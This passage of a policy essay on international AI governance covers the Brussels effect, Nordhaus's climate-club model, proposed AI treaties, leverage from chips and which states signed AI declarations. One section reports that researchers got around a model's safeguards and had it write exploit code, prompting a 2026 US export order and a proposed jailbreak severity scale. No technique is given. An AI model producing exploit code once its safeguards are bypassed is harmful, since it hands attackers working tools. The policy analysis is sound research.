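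*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) offers an early measure of the Act's reach, based on the privacy documents of companies that provide language models. The documents still used the GDPR's terms years after it took effect, but showed little trace of the AI Act. Only Mistral, which is based in the EU, named the Act. This is weak evidence about safety, because companies wouldn't describe their tests for dangerous capabilities in a privacy policy, and the study came out before the Commission could enforce the duties on these models. Even the GDPR's terms don't prove that the law changed practice, since a company can use them without handling anyone's data differently.

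Counting the countries with AI laws would also obscure large differences in penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in placing extra duties on high-impact uses, but it caps fines at 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars. The European Commission's original proposal for the EU's Act set a maximum of 30 million euros or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI has no fines. A company therefore has far more to lose by ignoring the EU's law than either of the others. Almada and Radu expect the EU's Act to produce a Brussels effect, along with a side effect that undermines the EU's ambition to spread its legislative text and values.

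The evidence on Chinese developers is mixed. Zhipu AI, one of the larger ones, joined OpenAI, Google and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, under which each company agreed to publish a plan for managing severe risks. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories of the EU's code in August 2025. But a company with few European customers has little reason to sign, so its absence is weak evidence of how carefully it tests its models. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that companies often make separate products for the Chinese market. A Chinese developer that already has separate domestic and export versions could apply EU rules only to the export version.

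Mok argues that the Brussels effect is weaker for AI than it was for online services, because the United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, and many countries want language models trained on their own languages and cultures. China has also offered outsiders another source of rules. Its 13-point action plan of July 2025 promised to share technology with other countries and proposed a leading role for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, in setting AI standards. Mok's essay contains no measurements, but his point about national models matters because the theory depends on companies selling across borders. Siegmann and Anderljung say that the de facto effect can never occur in an industry whose companies all sell only in their own countries, and they give the metal industry as an example. A government that replaces an imported model with a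 domestic one makes its country's AI market more like such an industry.

So far, the 2022 forecast has been more accurate about companies' formal commitments than about their products. It was also about a different text, and its most confident predictions concerned high-risk systems that the code does not cover. The conditions it identified could also change, for instance if US trade pressure led the EU to loosen its rules.

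### What the market does not carry

Developers can easily remove some safeguards for particular customers. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, so the company was already maintaining two versions. Classifiers run alongside a model, so a developer could in principle switch them off for one country and leave them on for another. Refusals that a model learned in training are harder to vary by region. Rules that shape training are therefore more likely to affect models sold abroad than rules that developers can satisfy with filters.

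Tests may also miss what matters to an outsider. Scholefield and colleagues point out that nobody can anticipate every situation in which an AI system could cause harm. Testers in London or Washington will probably begin with the languages and dangers they know. If small changes to a prompt can alter a result, translating the whole prompt could alter it much more. A model that reliably refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Amharic, and the hypothetical health ministry whose staff work in Amharic would be relying on a model that nobody had tested in that language.

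Market rules apply to sale and use, but much of the danger may arise earlier. A state that trains a powerful model for its own army sells nothing in Europe, so the size of the European market gives it no reason to hold back. The same is true of a laboratory that keeps its best system for internal research. Such states matter most in the containment problems discussed earlier, where one leak exposes everyone, yet this view hardly applies to them. Someone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards.

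*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises Bradford's theory for turning from a description of how rules spread into a claim that Europe's rules deserve to spread. Companies comply because they fear losing customers, which is not evidence that people abroad consent to the rules. A government may follow foreign standards for years and still resent them. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that governments in this position may want a larger part in the EU's rule-making. That would give them a reason to join a future agreement, provided that members had a real say in its terms.

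### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US export-control order required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known case in which the US government used export controls against a particular frontier AI model on national-security grounds.

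Anthropic said the government's letter contained no details of the concern. It said the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company replied that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the fault, although it also reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

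The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in a letter seen by Bloomberg News, credited the company with "significant progress" on the risks. On 30 June, after 18 days, the government withdrew all the controls. Lutnick announced that the two models no longer needed a licence for export, re-export or transfer to foreign nationals within the United States, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them.

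Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also stopped more harmless requests than before during routine programming. Users in Europe, Africa and Asia received the change together with Americans. Siegmann and Anderljung had judged a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter legislation than the EU. In this case, an American order changed a product worldwide without new legislation.

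Anthropic also proposed a common scale for rating "jailbreaks", the techniques that get around a model's safeguards, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a technique by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Anthropic hopes that this work and its closer cooperation with the US government might be the start of a template for global coordination. If the scale becomes standard, outsiders will benefit from it without having helped to decide what counts as severe.

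The order also showed a weakness of relying on the market for safety. A ministry that had built its services on Fable 5 lost the model that evening, and its government had no treaty right to notice or appeal. The loss was temporary, and older models could do much of the work, but other cases may be worse. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners.

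Governments friendly to the US fared no better than others. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity on 25 June, while the suspension was still in force. They signed it at an event for Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative that had 24 members by the newspaper's count, including the UK, Japan, India and Germany. The order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for citizens of member states. British users lost Fable 5 even though the UK's own institute had helped to test it. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 the day after the event were all American.

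## The view that outsiders join when access depends on membership

The third view is that states lose very little at present by staying out of an AI agreement, and will join once staying out means losing chips, models or customers. In June 2026, for example, membership of Pax Silica did not help any government keep access to Fable 5, so access to the model was no reason to join. The proposed remedy is a club, an agreement that reserves benefits for members or penalizes outsiders. No broad AI safety agreement works this way yet, so the case rests on economic models and on proposals that apply them.

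### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out the best-known version of this view, for climate change. He accepts Barrett's conclusion that voluntary agreements stay small, and adds a penalty for non-members. Members agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon dioxide, which each can reach through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus rejects duties based on the carbon content of goods because they are complicated and cover too few emissions. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so such a duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

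The threats in Barrett's games are weak because members can punish an outsider only by abandoning their own restraint, which hurts them too. A tariff acts on trade, so members can impose it and keep cutting emissions. A small tariff can even benefit the country that charges it, because foreign exporters bear part of the cost. Many other sanctions hurt the country that imposes them. Nordhaus's example is European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would probably raise energy prices in Europe.

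He simulated the club with 15 regions, some of them single countries, such as China and India, and others groups, such as the European Union. He tried four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10%, making 44 combinations. For each one, a program picked regions at random, switched them in or out of the club, and kept the change if it benefited those regions. It stopped when it could find no group that gained by switching. The results he reports include these:

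| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions in the club, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $50 | 2% | Unstable, 2.9 on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | Unstable, 3.9 on average |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

His worked example shows where the incentive comes from. The United States is deciding whether to join a club that the other rich countries have already joined, with a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4%. Without the tariff, it would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining. With the tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining. Much of the difference is the $36.7 billion it would gain, as a member, from tariffs on countries still outside. That gain disappears once everyone has joined, but being left out would still be costly.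 Nordhaus estimates that it would cost the United States $10 billion a year if every other region were in the club, even with a tariff of only 2%.

The club fails at $100 because joining requires a larger price increase while the tariff for staying out remains the same. A large country might choose a price of $2.50 on its own when the club requires $25, and $10 when the club requires $100. Going from $10 to $100 costs it far more than going from $2.50 to $25. AI agreements also differ in how much they require. An agreement on testing requires a leading state to accept some expense and delay, whereas an agreement to halt the training of more capable systems requires it to give up those systems. A trade penalty large enough to persuade a state to join the first could be much too small for the second.

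The regions that found it hardest to cut emissions joined least often. Canada joined in 88% of the combinations with a tariff, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and South Africa, whose economy is carbon-intensive, in 45%. If AI follows the same pattern, a club will recruit states that build little AI more easily than those whose restraint matters most.

Nordhaus presents his results as an extended example, and his numbers do not apply to AI. His model has a single period, allows only one club and assumes that outsiders never retaliate. It leaves out damage that becomes catastrophic past a threshold, which many AI safety researchers fear. It also measures compliance with one number, the carbon price. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computation used to train a model. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, regulation would start at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵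 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

### The tipping point

In the twenty-state example, four states adopt a safety measure and sixteen enjoy the result. Let each member now impose a loss of 0.25 on every outsider, at no cost to itself. When there are k members, an outsider gets k − 0.25k = 0.75k. If it joins, it escapes the penalties, adds 1 to everyone's payoff and pays 3.5, so it ends up with k + 1 − 3.5 = k − 2.5. Joining is better when

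k − 2.5 > 0.75k, which means k > 10.

The coalition of four stays small because an outsider gets 3, down from 4, but would get only 1.5 by joining. With ten members, an outsider gets 7.5 either way. With eleven, it gets 8.25 outside and 8.5 inside, so it joins, which makes joining still more attractive to the next state. When nineteen states are members, the last outsider would get 14.25 by staying out and gets 16.5 by joining.

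A group that starts with five to ten members shrinks. In a coalition of ten, for instance, each member gets 6.5 and could get 6.75 by leaving. The same twenty states with the same penalty can therefore end up with an agreement of four members or of all twenty, depending on how many join at the start. An agreement may be small because it started small, so its size is poor evidence that the remaining states could never be persuaded.

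The tipping point depends on the size of the penalty. If each member imposes a penalty of 0.5, an outsider breaks even when there are five members. If the penalty is below about 0.13 per member, the last state stays out even when the other nineteen have joined. If the safety measure cost 6 instead of 3.5, an outsider would lose 5 by joining, but nineteen members imposing 0.25 each would penalize it only 4.75 for staying out. Nordhaus found the same failure at a carbon price of $100 a ton.

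### When penalties cost the members something

Nordhaus's tariff can pay for itself, but refusing to sell chips loses the seller customers. If each member loses 0.1 for every outsider it penalises, the four founders would each lose 1.6 by penalising sixteen outsiders. The agreement is worth only 0.5 to each of them, so they would drop the penalties. Joining also becomes less attractive, because a new member has to help penalise the remaining outsiders. An outsider then gains by joining only when the agreement has at least thirteen members.

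The members also have a reason to free-ride on one another's enforcement. If there are fourteen of them, each loses 0.6 by penalising the six outsiders. A member that quietly keeps trading with the outsiders avoids that loss while the other thirteen still impose the penalties. If every member reasons this way, the outsiders face no penalties at all.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of membership. In the example, a member that kept trading with outsiders to save 0.6 would itself become an outsider and lose 3.25 to the other members' penalties. They argue that this reverses the usual coordination problem, because states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. They concede that the stricter version needs more political will at the start.

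### Three proposals for AI

The researchers propose a new International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. To qualify, a country would need laws that meet international minimum standards and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, countries would have to license the training of models with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that do this training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips and models to those countries. The scheme follows existing arrangements in aviation, shipping and finance. It leaves out military AI because the researchers expect progress there to be slower. Two of the twelve researchers work at Microsoft, which would have to comply but would also benefit from uniform rules.

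The scheme makes allowances for states that want to comply but cannot. The organisation could monitor companies on a government's behalf, so a small state would not have to pay to build its own technical agency. Nordhaus similarly suggests exempting countries below some level of income per person from a member's obligations.

The import rule may not affect the hypothetical middle-income state at all. In one version, Trager and colleagues require only that any AI used to develop a product come from a certified country. The state trains no models, and its textile exporters could design their cloth with a certified American model and keep selling to members while their government stayed outside. Only the optional limits on exports of chips and models would give the state a reason to join.

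Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which public bodies such as the AI safety institutes would audit models above a computation threshold. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that development paused. Ideally the treaty would also cover military models. They review several incentives for joining that others have suggested, including joint research, shared technology and trade limits like those Trager and colleagues propose. They write that other states could have a powerful incentive to sign if leading AI states such as the United States and China adopted such trade limits.

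The draft agreement from the MIRI Technical Governance Team would require much more. It would halt progress towards superintelligence by limiting the scale of training and banning some research, and only its parties would have access to advanced chips, which would be monitored. A state that joined could keep running existing AI applications on those chips, while a state that refused would lose its supply of them.

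| | Certification scheme | Conditional treaty | Halt on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Trade with members, shared safe technology, help with monitoring | Joint research and shared technology are among the options reviewed | Continued use of monitored chips |
| Penalty for outsiders | Members refuse their AI products and may withhold chips and models | Trade limits are among the options reviewed | Loss of chip supply |
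| Main terms of entry | Licensing laws and a regulator that meet the standards | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Limits on training, a ban on some research, monitoring of chips |

The economic models suggest that penalties work least well for the most demanding proposals. The certification scheme resembles Nordhaus's club at $25, with moderate obligations and a broad trade penalty. The halt resembles the club at $100, although its penalty is also heavier than a tariff of a few per cent. Supporters of the halt can answer that a state convinced of the danger would value the halt for its own sake and need little inducement. But then shared belief would be the main reason states joined, and access to chips would matter mainly for states that did not share it.

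Trager et al. and Scholefield et al. both cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties achieve their aims more often when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. This gives the club some support that doesn't come from economic theory. The support is indirect, because governments often have commercial reasons to keep a trade treaty, and those reasons would not apply to a safety treaty with a trade penalty attached.

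### Technology in return for restraint

A club can also offer outsiders something they lack. The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. In an AI version, a state would agree not to build dangerous systems and accept monitoring of its data centres. In exchange, the leading states would supply it with chips, or with access to models for its hospitals, schools and companies.

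In the twenty-state example, suppose that members receive technology worth 1 to each of them, and that the penalty is again 0.25 per member and members lose nothing by imposing it. Before counting the penalty it avoids, an outsider then loses 1.5 rather than 2.5 by joining, so it breaks even when the club has six members rather than ten. If the technology were worth more than 2.5, the club would need no penalty.

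Barrett found that payments between states achieve little because nothing binds the payers to keep paying. Offering technology may work better, since the supplier can profit from selling it and so has its own reason to continue. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by Dennis and others that sharing benefits may appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. But that motive also makes it harder to reserve access for members, because a state seeking customers will want to sell to outsiders too.

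Members may also disagree over how to share the technology. Nordhaus excludes payments from his club for this reason. In his example, three regions have 300 to divide, and any two can outvote the third. If they agree on 100 each, two of them can propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third. The third region can then make one of the others a better offer, so a majority can always overturn the current division. A club that allocated scarce chips by negotiation could face the same disputes every year. A fixed rule, such as the right of every member to buy at the market price, would avoid some of these disputes but do less for the poorest members.

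The nuclear bargain was also between unequal states. Its inspections check the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons, as Trager and colleagues point out. An AI treaty that inspected only the states behind the leaders would leave the laboratories with the most capable systems unchecked. Trager and colleagues add that the nuclear powers shared an interest in stopping anyone else from getting nuclear weapons, whereas the interests of the leading AI states diverge more.

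### Who has to be in the founding group

Counting members is misleading when a few states control what outsiders need. Suppose two of the twenty states make nearly all the advanced chips, and together they can impose a loss of 3 on any state they refuse to supply. An outsider loses only 2.5 by joining, so these two founders are enough to bring in everybody else. But if one of the two keeps selling, the outsider can buy from that one, and its loss from staying out may fall close to zero. Existing export control groups have a "no undercut" policy to stop a buyer refused by one member from buying from another, but the policy does not bind suppliers outside the group.

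For AI, this makes the relationship between the United States and China the main difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues say that both would have to be parties for their treaty to be effective, and the MIRI team says the same of its own proposed agreement, yet the rivalry between the two countries makes an agreement hard to reach. The club's penalties might bring in Brazil or Kenya once the United States and China had agreed, but they do not explain how those two would come to agree.

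Trager and colleagues would start with a smaller group of aligned states while wider talks continue, because such states trust one another more, can share sensitive information and can set up an organisation faster. A small agreement would also give its members an alternative if the wider talks failed, which might make other states more willing to compromise. They acknowledge that states left out at the start may see the standards as illegitimate and ignore them. A group of close allies might also be too small to reach the tipping point. Or it might lead its rivals to form their own club, a possibility that Nordhaus's model leaves out.

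A founding group that only just passes the tipping point is fragile. With the costless penalty of 0.25, a coalition of twelve grows, but if two members leave before anyone else joins, the other ten each gain by leaving too, and the coalition shrinks to four. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade of exits from their own scheme. They also warn that powerful states with divergent interests could clash over the organisation's policies. To ease such clashes, they suggest reserving places on the governing board for whichever states have the most advanced AI industries at the time, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. States with smaller industries would also need some protected voice, or the arrangement would confirm their suspicion that other states control the rules.

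### How much leverage chips give, and for how long

Computing power attracts treaty designers because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues quote from Sastry and others. A few companies make most advanced chips, and a government can count chips and track shipments but cannot track ideas in the same way. Losing access to new chips is a serious penalty for a state that wants to train a large model and has no chip industry.

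Access to chips is a weaker reason to join for a state that only wants to use AI. Running a model takes far less computing power than creating it, so a modest stock of chips would keep many government services going. Outsiders also keep the chips they already own. Researchers have proposed chips with built-in identifiers that would report their location, but Scholefield and colleagues note that the technology needs more work and that governments might have to modify or replace existing hardware.

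Better algorithms weaken this leverage further. If they halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²³ in a little over three years, and the chips an outsider already had could build ten such systems in the time one takes today. Proponents reply that the threshold can be lowered as methods improve. One of the treaty proposals would review it at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months. Lowering the threshold keeps the rules up to date for members but does much less to constrain outsiders, who are not bound by it and are limited only by the shortage of chips.

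An embargo also gives outsiders a reason to make their own chips, and any new supplier can count on selling to the buyers the club has cut off. The club's leverage is therefore likely to be greatest in the first years. That may be long enough to bring most states in, but they will stay only while leaving would make them worse off. If the penalty in the twenty-state example fell from 0.25 to 0.1 after all twenty had joined, a state would gain 0.6 by leaving. A club built on chips would need another excludable benefit, such as access to its markets, before the threat of an embargo lost its force.

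### Whether sharing technology adds to the danger

More useful technology is a stronger inducement to join, but it can also do more harm if a member misuses it or lets it leak. A state given a large cluster of advanced chips for medical research could use them to train something else. Sharing a copy of a powerful model would be riskier still, because many more actors can run an advanced model than can build one.

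Even inspections can spread dangerous knowledge, because inspectors who check a leading laboratory may learn how it trains its models. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to discover technological secrets. In their scheme, each government therefore inspects its own companies, and the international body checks the government. They also suggest that a state could recommend a safety standard without revealing the technical reason for it, though other governments may find an unexplained warning less convincing. These precautions protect secrets but make compliance harder to trust, since every member has to rely on its rivals' regulators.

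A leading state could reduce the risk of sharing by lending the technology instead of giving it away. It could keep the model on its own servers and offer access through the internet, or supply chips on condition that inspectors can monitor their use, as the MIRI team proposes. Either arrangement would let the supplier withdraw the technology after a breach, but also for any other reason, and the order of June 2026 gives governments good grounds to worry about that. Members could rely more on a promise of access if the treaty gave them a right to notice and appeal, but a supplier that believed it faced an emergency would be reluctant to wait for the appeal.

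### Trade law

A club that restricts trade would have to comply with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which generally forbid members to discriminate among one another. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, warns that some governments' export controls on advanced chips could violate these norms, but also notes that trade agreements contain exceptions for aims such as public health, privacy and national security. A club could more easily use these exceptions to justify refusing a model that has failed a safety test than refusing a safe product because its maker's government has not joined. The second refusal looks more like pressure on that government than protection against a dangerous product.

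The certification scheme partly answers this objection, because a country would qualify by meeting published standards rather than by belonging to an alliance. A scheme that withheld certification from a rival for political reasons would lose that defence, however, and the security exception is harder to use because the scheme covers only civilian AI.

Nordhaus thought it unwise to fit his tariff into the existing exceptions in trade law, since it applies to all of a country's goods and ignores how far the country falls short. He wanted governments to amend national and international trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation against it, though he warned that the open trading system had taken decades to build and that a club should put it at risk only if the benefits were clear. An amendment to the WTO's basic rule against discrimination takes effect only when every member has accepted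 it, so the outsiders that the tariff was meant to pressure could veto it. The club's members could promise one another not to bring complaints, but an outsider that belonged to the WTO could still challenge the tariff.

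## The view that staying out is a refusal, an exclusion or a hedge

Governments outside an AI agreement seldom accept that they are free-riding on it. The United States has argued that safety agreements would slow the country that leads in AI and help its rivals. Many developing states say that others wrote the rules without them, and some could not afford to comply. Other governments hedge by joining rival groups so that they depend on neither. Any of these reasons could be a pretext for free-riding. The agreements that governments signed or declined to sign between 2023 and 2026 provide a rough check on their stated reasons.

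### The American case against safety treaties

McBride and Thierer published *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) thirteen days before the US government refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. They consider the American lead in AI central to the country's national security, so they argue that a limit on AI would harm the United States more than any other country. They expect rivals to refuse to sign, or to sign and cheat once their security is at stake. The limit would then bind only the United States, and its rivals could catch up or overtake it.

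They also doubt that anyone could check compliance. Nuclear treaties had a clear goal, and the parts of a weapon were often scarce, expensive or hard to move. To check a rival's AI system, inspectors would probably need deep access to its models, data and code, which neither companies nor governments are likely to grant. Treaty designers reply that inspectors could count chips instead of reading code. McBride and Thierer accept that training the best systems still takes enormous resources, but they say this is changing rapidly. If they are right, counting chips will become less effective each year.

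Another objection, from McBride and Thierer, is that governments with opposed values have little chance of agreeing on how an "aligned" model should behave, because even people within a single country disagree about it. A treaty that limited what models may do could also limit speech that the US Constitution protects.

On this account the United States is not free-riding. Its companies and its government's testing centre do much of the safety work that other countries use, and it would give up the most under a treaty. The fear of losing the lead resembles the outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model where the laggard exploits the leader's pause, but in the model the leader still pauses because it fears a catastrophe. McBride and Thierer think AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, so they see little benefit in a treaty to weigh against losing the lead. Someone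 who thought the danger was greater could accept all they say about rivals and still want a treaty. The US government itself judged restraint worthwhile in June 2026, when it issued an order that took Fable 5 away from every customer for more than two weeks.

The argument is also much stronger against a future binding treaty than against the texts governments have been offered, which are too vague to slow a laboratory down much. McBride and Thierer complain that existing agreements are aspirational and unclear about how anyone would carry them out.

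The Paris declaration of February 2025 was such a text, and two governments refused to sign it for nearly opposite reasons. The United States objected to the declaration's direction, and its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The British government wanted the declaration to do more, saying that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

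### States that were not in the room

In 2024 the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI counted which countries took part in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South and about 61% of the UN's 193 members, took part in none.

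The figure doesn't explain why states are absent. A government cannot decide to join the G7 or the G20, so its absence from their statements doesn't show whether it is willing to contribute. But the OECD lets non-members adhere to its principles, as Brazil and Egypt have done, so a state that never asked to adhere had at least some choice. The count also deliberately leaves out the UN, where the 118 states had a voice. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and the other by China.

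Exclusion from the Council of Europe convention is partly legal. Only the Council's members, the European Union and the outside states that helped to draft the text may sign it. Any other state must wait until the convention is in force and then be invited to join. LexBlog describes the treaty as open to any state in the world, subject to unanimous approval. Under these rules, India or Kenya could not have signed in 2026 even if it had wanted to. The Council's June 2026 list of signatories has only five non-member states, all of which had helped to negotiate the convention: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

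China presented its new organisation, WAICO, as the answer to this complaint. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, President Xi Jinping said in Shanghai in July 2026 that China was answering the call of the global South. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same audience that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

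If exclusion was keeping states out, they should join once they are let in, and many did. *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, in The Straits Times, reports that the first 29 signatories of the WAICO agreement included ten African and twelve Asian countries. But WAICO also offers access to technology and, as far as anyone has reported, requires little in return, so these governments may have joined for the benefits. Offering them a real say in an agreement with demanding duties would be a better test, but nobody has done so yet. WAICO's members may also have little influence. China proposed the organization, hosts its headquarters and is the official keeper of the treaty, and it is not clear how much of the text the other signatories wrote.

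### When compliance costs too much

A small state's objection to the cost is clearest when the expense is the same for every member. Suppose an agreement required each member to run a testing institute with a hundred specialists, at 20 million dollars a year. A country with an annual output of 3 trillion dollars would spend about 0.0007% of it. A country with an output of 10 billion would spend 0.2%, a share three hundred times as large. The smaller country would also have to recruit a hundred specialists and keep them, when foreign laboratories could offer several times the salary.

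The expense might achieve very little, since a weak institute adds almost nothing to the testing methods that the strongest institutes have already published. The small state can therefore object that the duty is wasteful as well as unfair. It could contribute more by reporting AI incidents or by securing whatever advanced systems it hosts. An agreement that called for these contributions, and paid for securing the systems, would remove the objection. A government that still stayed out would look more like a free-rider.

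Even a treaty without such duties takes administrative work. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the Council of Europe convention, lists a vote in parliament, talks between ministries, a legal review and new domestic rules as steps that ratification may require. A ministry with few lawyers will take longer over these, and outsiders may mistake the delay for reluctance.

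### Who signed and who declined

Four summits on AI have produced declarations since 2023.

| Declaration | Signatories | Absent from among the US, China and the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | US and UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | None |

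Free-riding cannot explain these changes, because the declarations are not binding and a government that declined to sign escaped no burden. McBride and Thierer support their doubts about China by citing its refusal to endorse a non-binding blueprint on military AI. But China signed three of these four declarations, as many as the United States. Neither those signatures nor one refusal shows whether China would keep a binding treaty.

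The American signature in New Delhi also shows how little such a text can commit a government to. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it contained only voluntary initiatives. The number of signatories roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, while the subject of the summits widened from the dangers of the most capable systems to economic development and access. More governments joined as the texts had less to do with safety, which Barrett's argument about consensus would predict, but the hosts had also invited more of them.

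The Council of Europe convention has gained members more slowly. It had ten signatories on the first day, in September 2024, including the United States under President Biden. Later signatories listed in the Dutch Treaty Database include Canada and Japan, which signed on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit ended without an American signature. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed in December 2025, Armenia in January 2026 and Albania in June.

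Fifteen of the 21 signatories are Council of Europe states outside the European Union. No EU country has signed in its own name, so the three ratifications that the convention needs from Council members will probably have to come from these fifteen. By the autumn of 2026 none of them had ratified. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, as reported by Portfolio, explains this by calling the convention "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but has so far worked as a signal. By signing, a government gains a reputation for supporting human rights in AI, and the text is loose enough that the government need not change much at home. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, once a government has signed, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

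There may also be a political reason for the delay. Once the convention is in force, its members will meet as a Conference of the Parties, which could interpret the text, monitor how governments apply it and gradually settle what they expect of one another. A government that signed a loose text may not want that process to begin. If so, the convention's signatories are holding back because they do not know what they would be agreeing to, much like a state that refuses to sign. Slow procedure would produce the same delay, and ratifications over the next few years should help show which explanation is right.

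### The growth of Pax Silica and WAICO

The two newest groups have grown faster. Pax Silica began in December 2025 with a few close American partners, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed its declaration in January 2026, and India signed in February, during the New Delhi summit. By 22 October it had 25 signatories, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute.

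WAICO's 29 founders, including Russia, Brazil, Pakistan, Indonesia, Serbia and Cuba, signed on 16 July. The Beijing news site Qianlong (2026) reported that eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. That makes 37, and at least one more must have signed by 9 November, when a spokesman for China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the financial news outlet Yicai (2026). Georgia had also been among the first to sign the Council of Europe convention, so a government can evidently support both a European treaty on human rights in AI and a Chinese-led organisation.

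China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, in a decision that Beijing Daily (2026) published in full. China's foreign ministry said the country was the first to ratify. On 18 November, Vesti.ru (2026) reported that Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed a decree accepting the agreement and that the Russian foreign ministry still had to notify China.

It is unclear whether the agreement has entered into force. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, says that it takes effect on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. The Chinese decision and the foreign ministry's statement give no date. If the agreement needs more than two or three ratifications, it was probably not in force at the start of December. WAICO would then be in the same position as the Council of Europe convention, with many signatures and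 few ratifications, although it is two years younger.

Russia's government accepted the WAICO treaty by decree. Under Russian law, parliament has to ratify a treaty that makes an international organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia, so the use of a decree suggests that the government's lawyers did not think WAICO could make such decisions.

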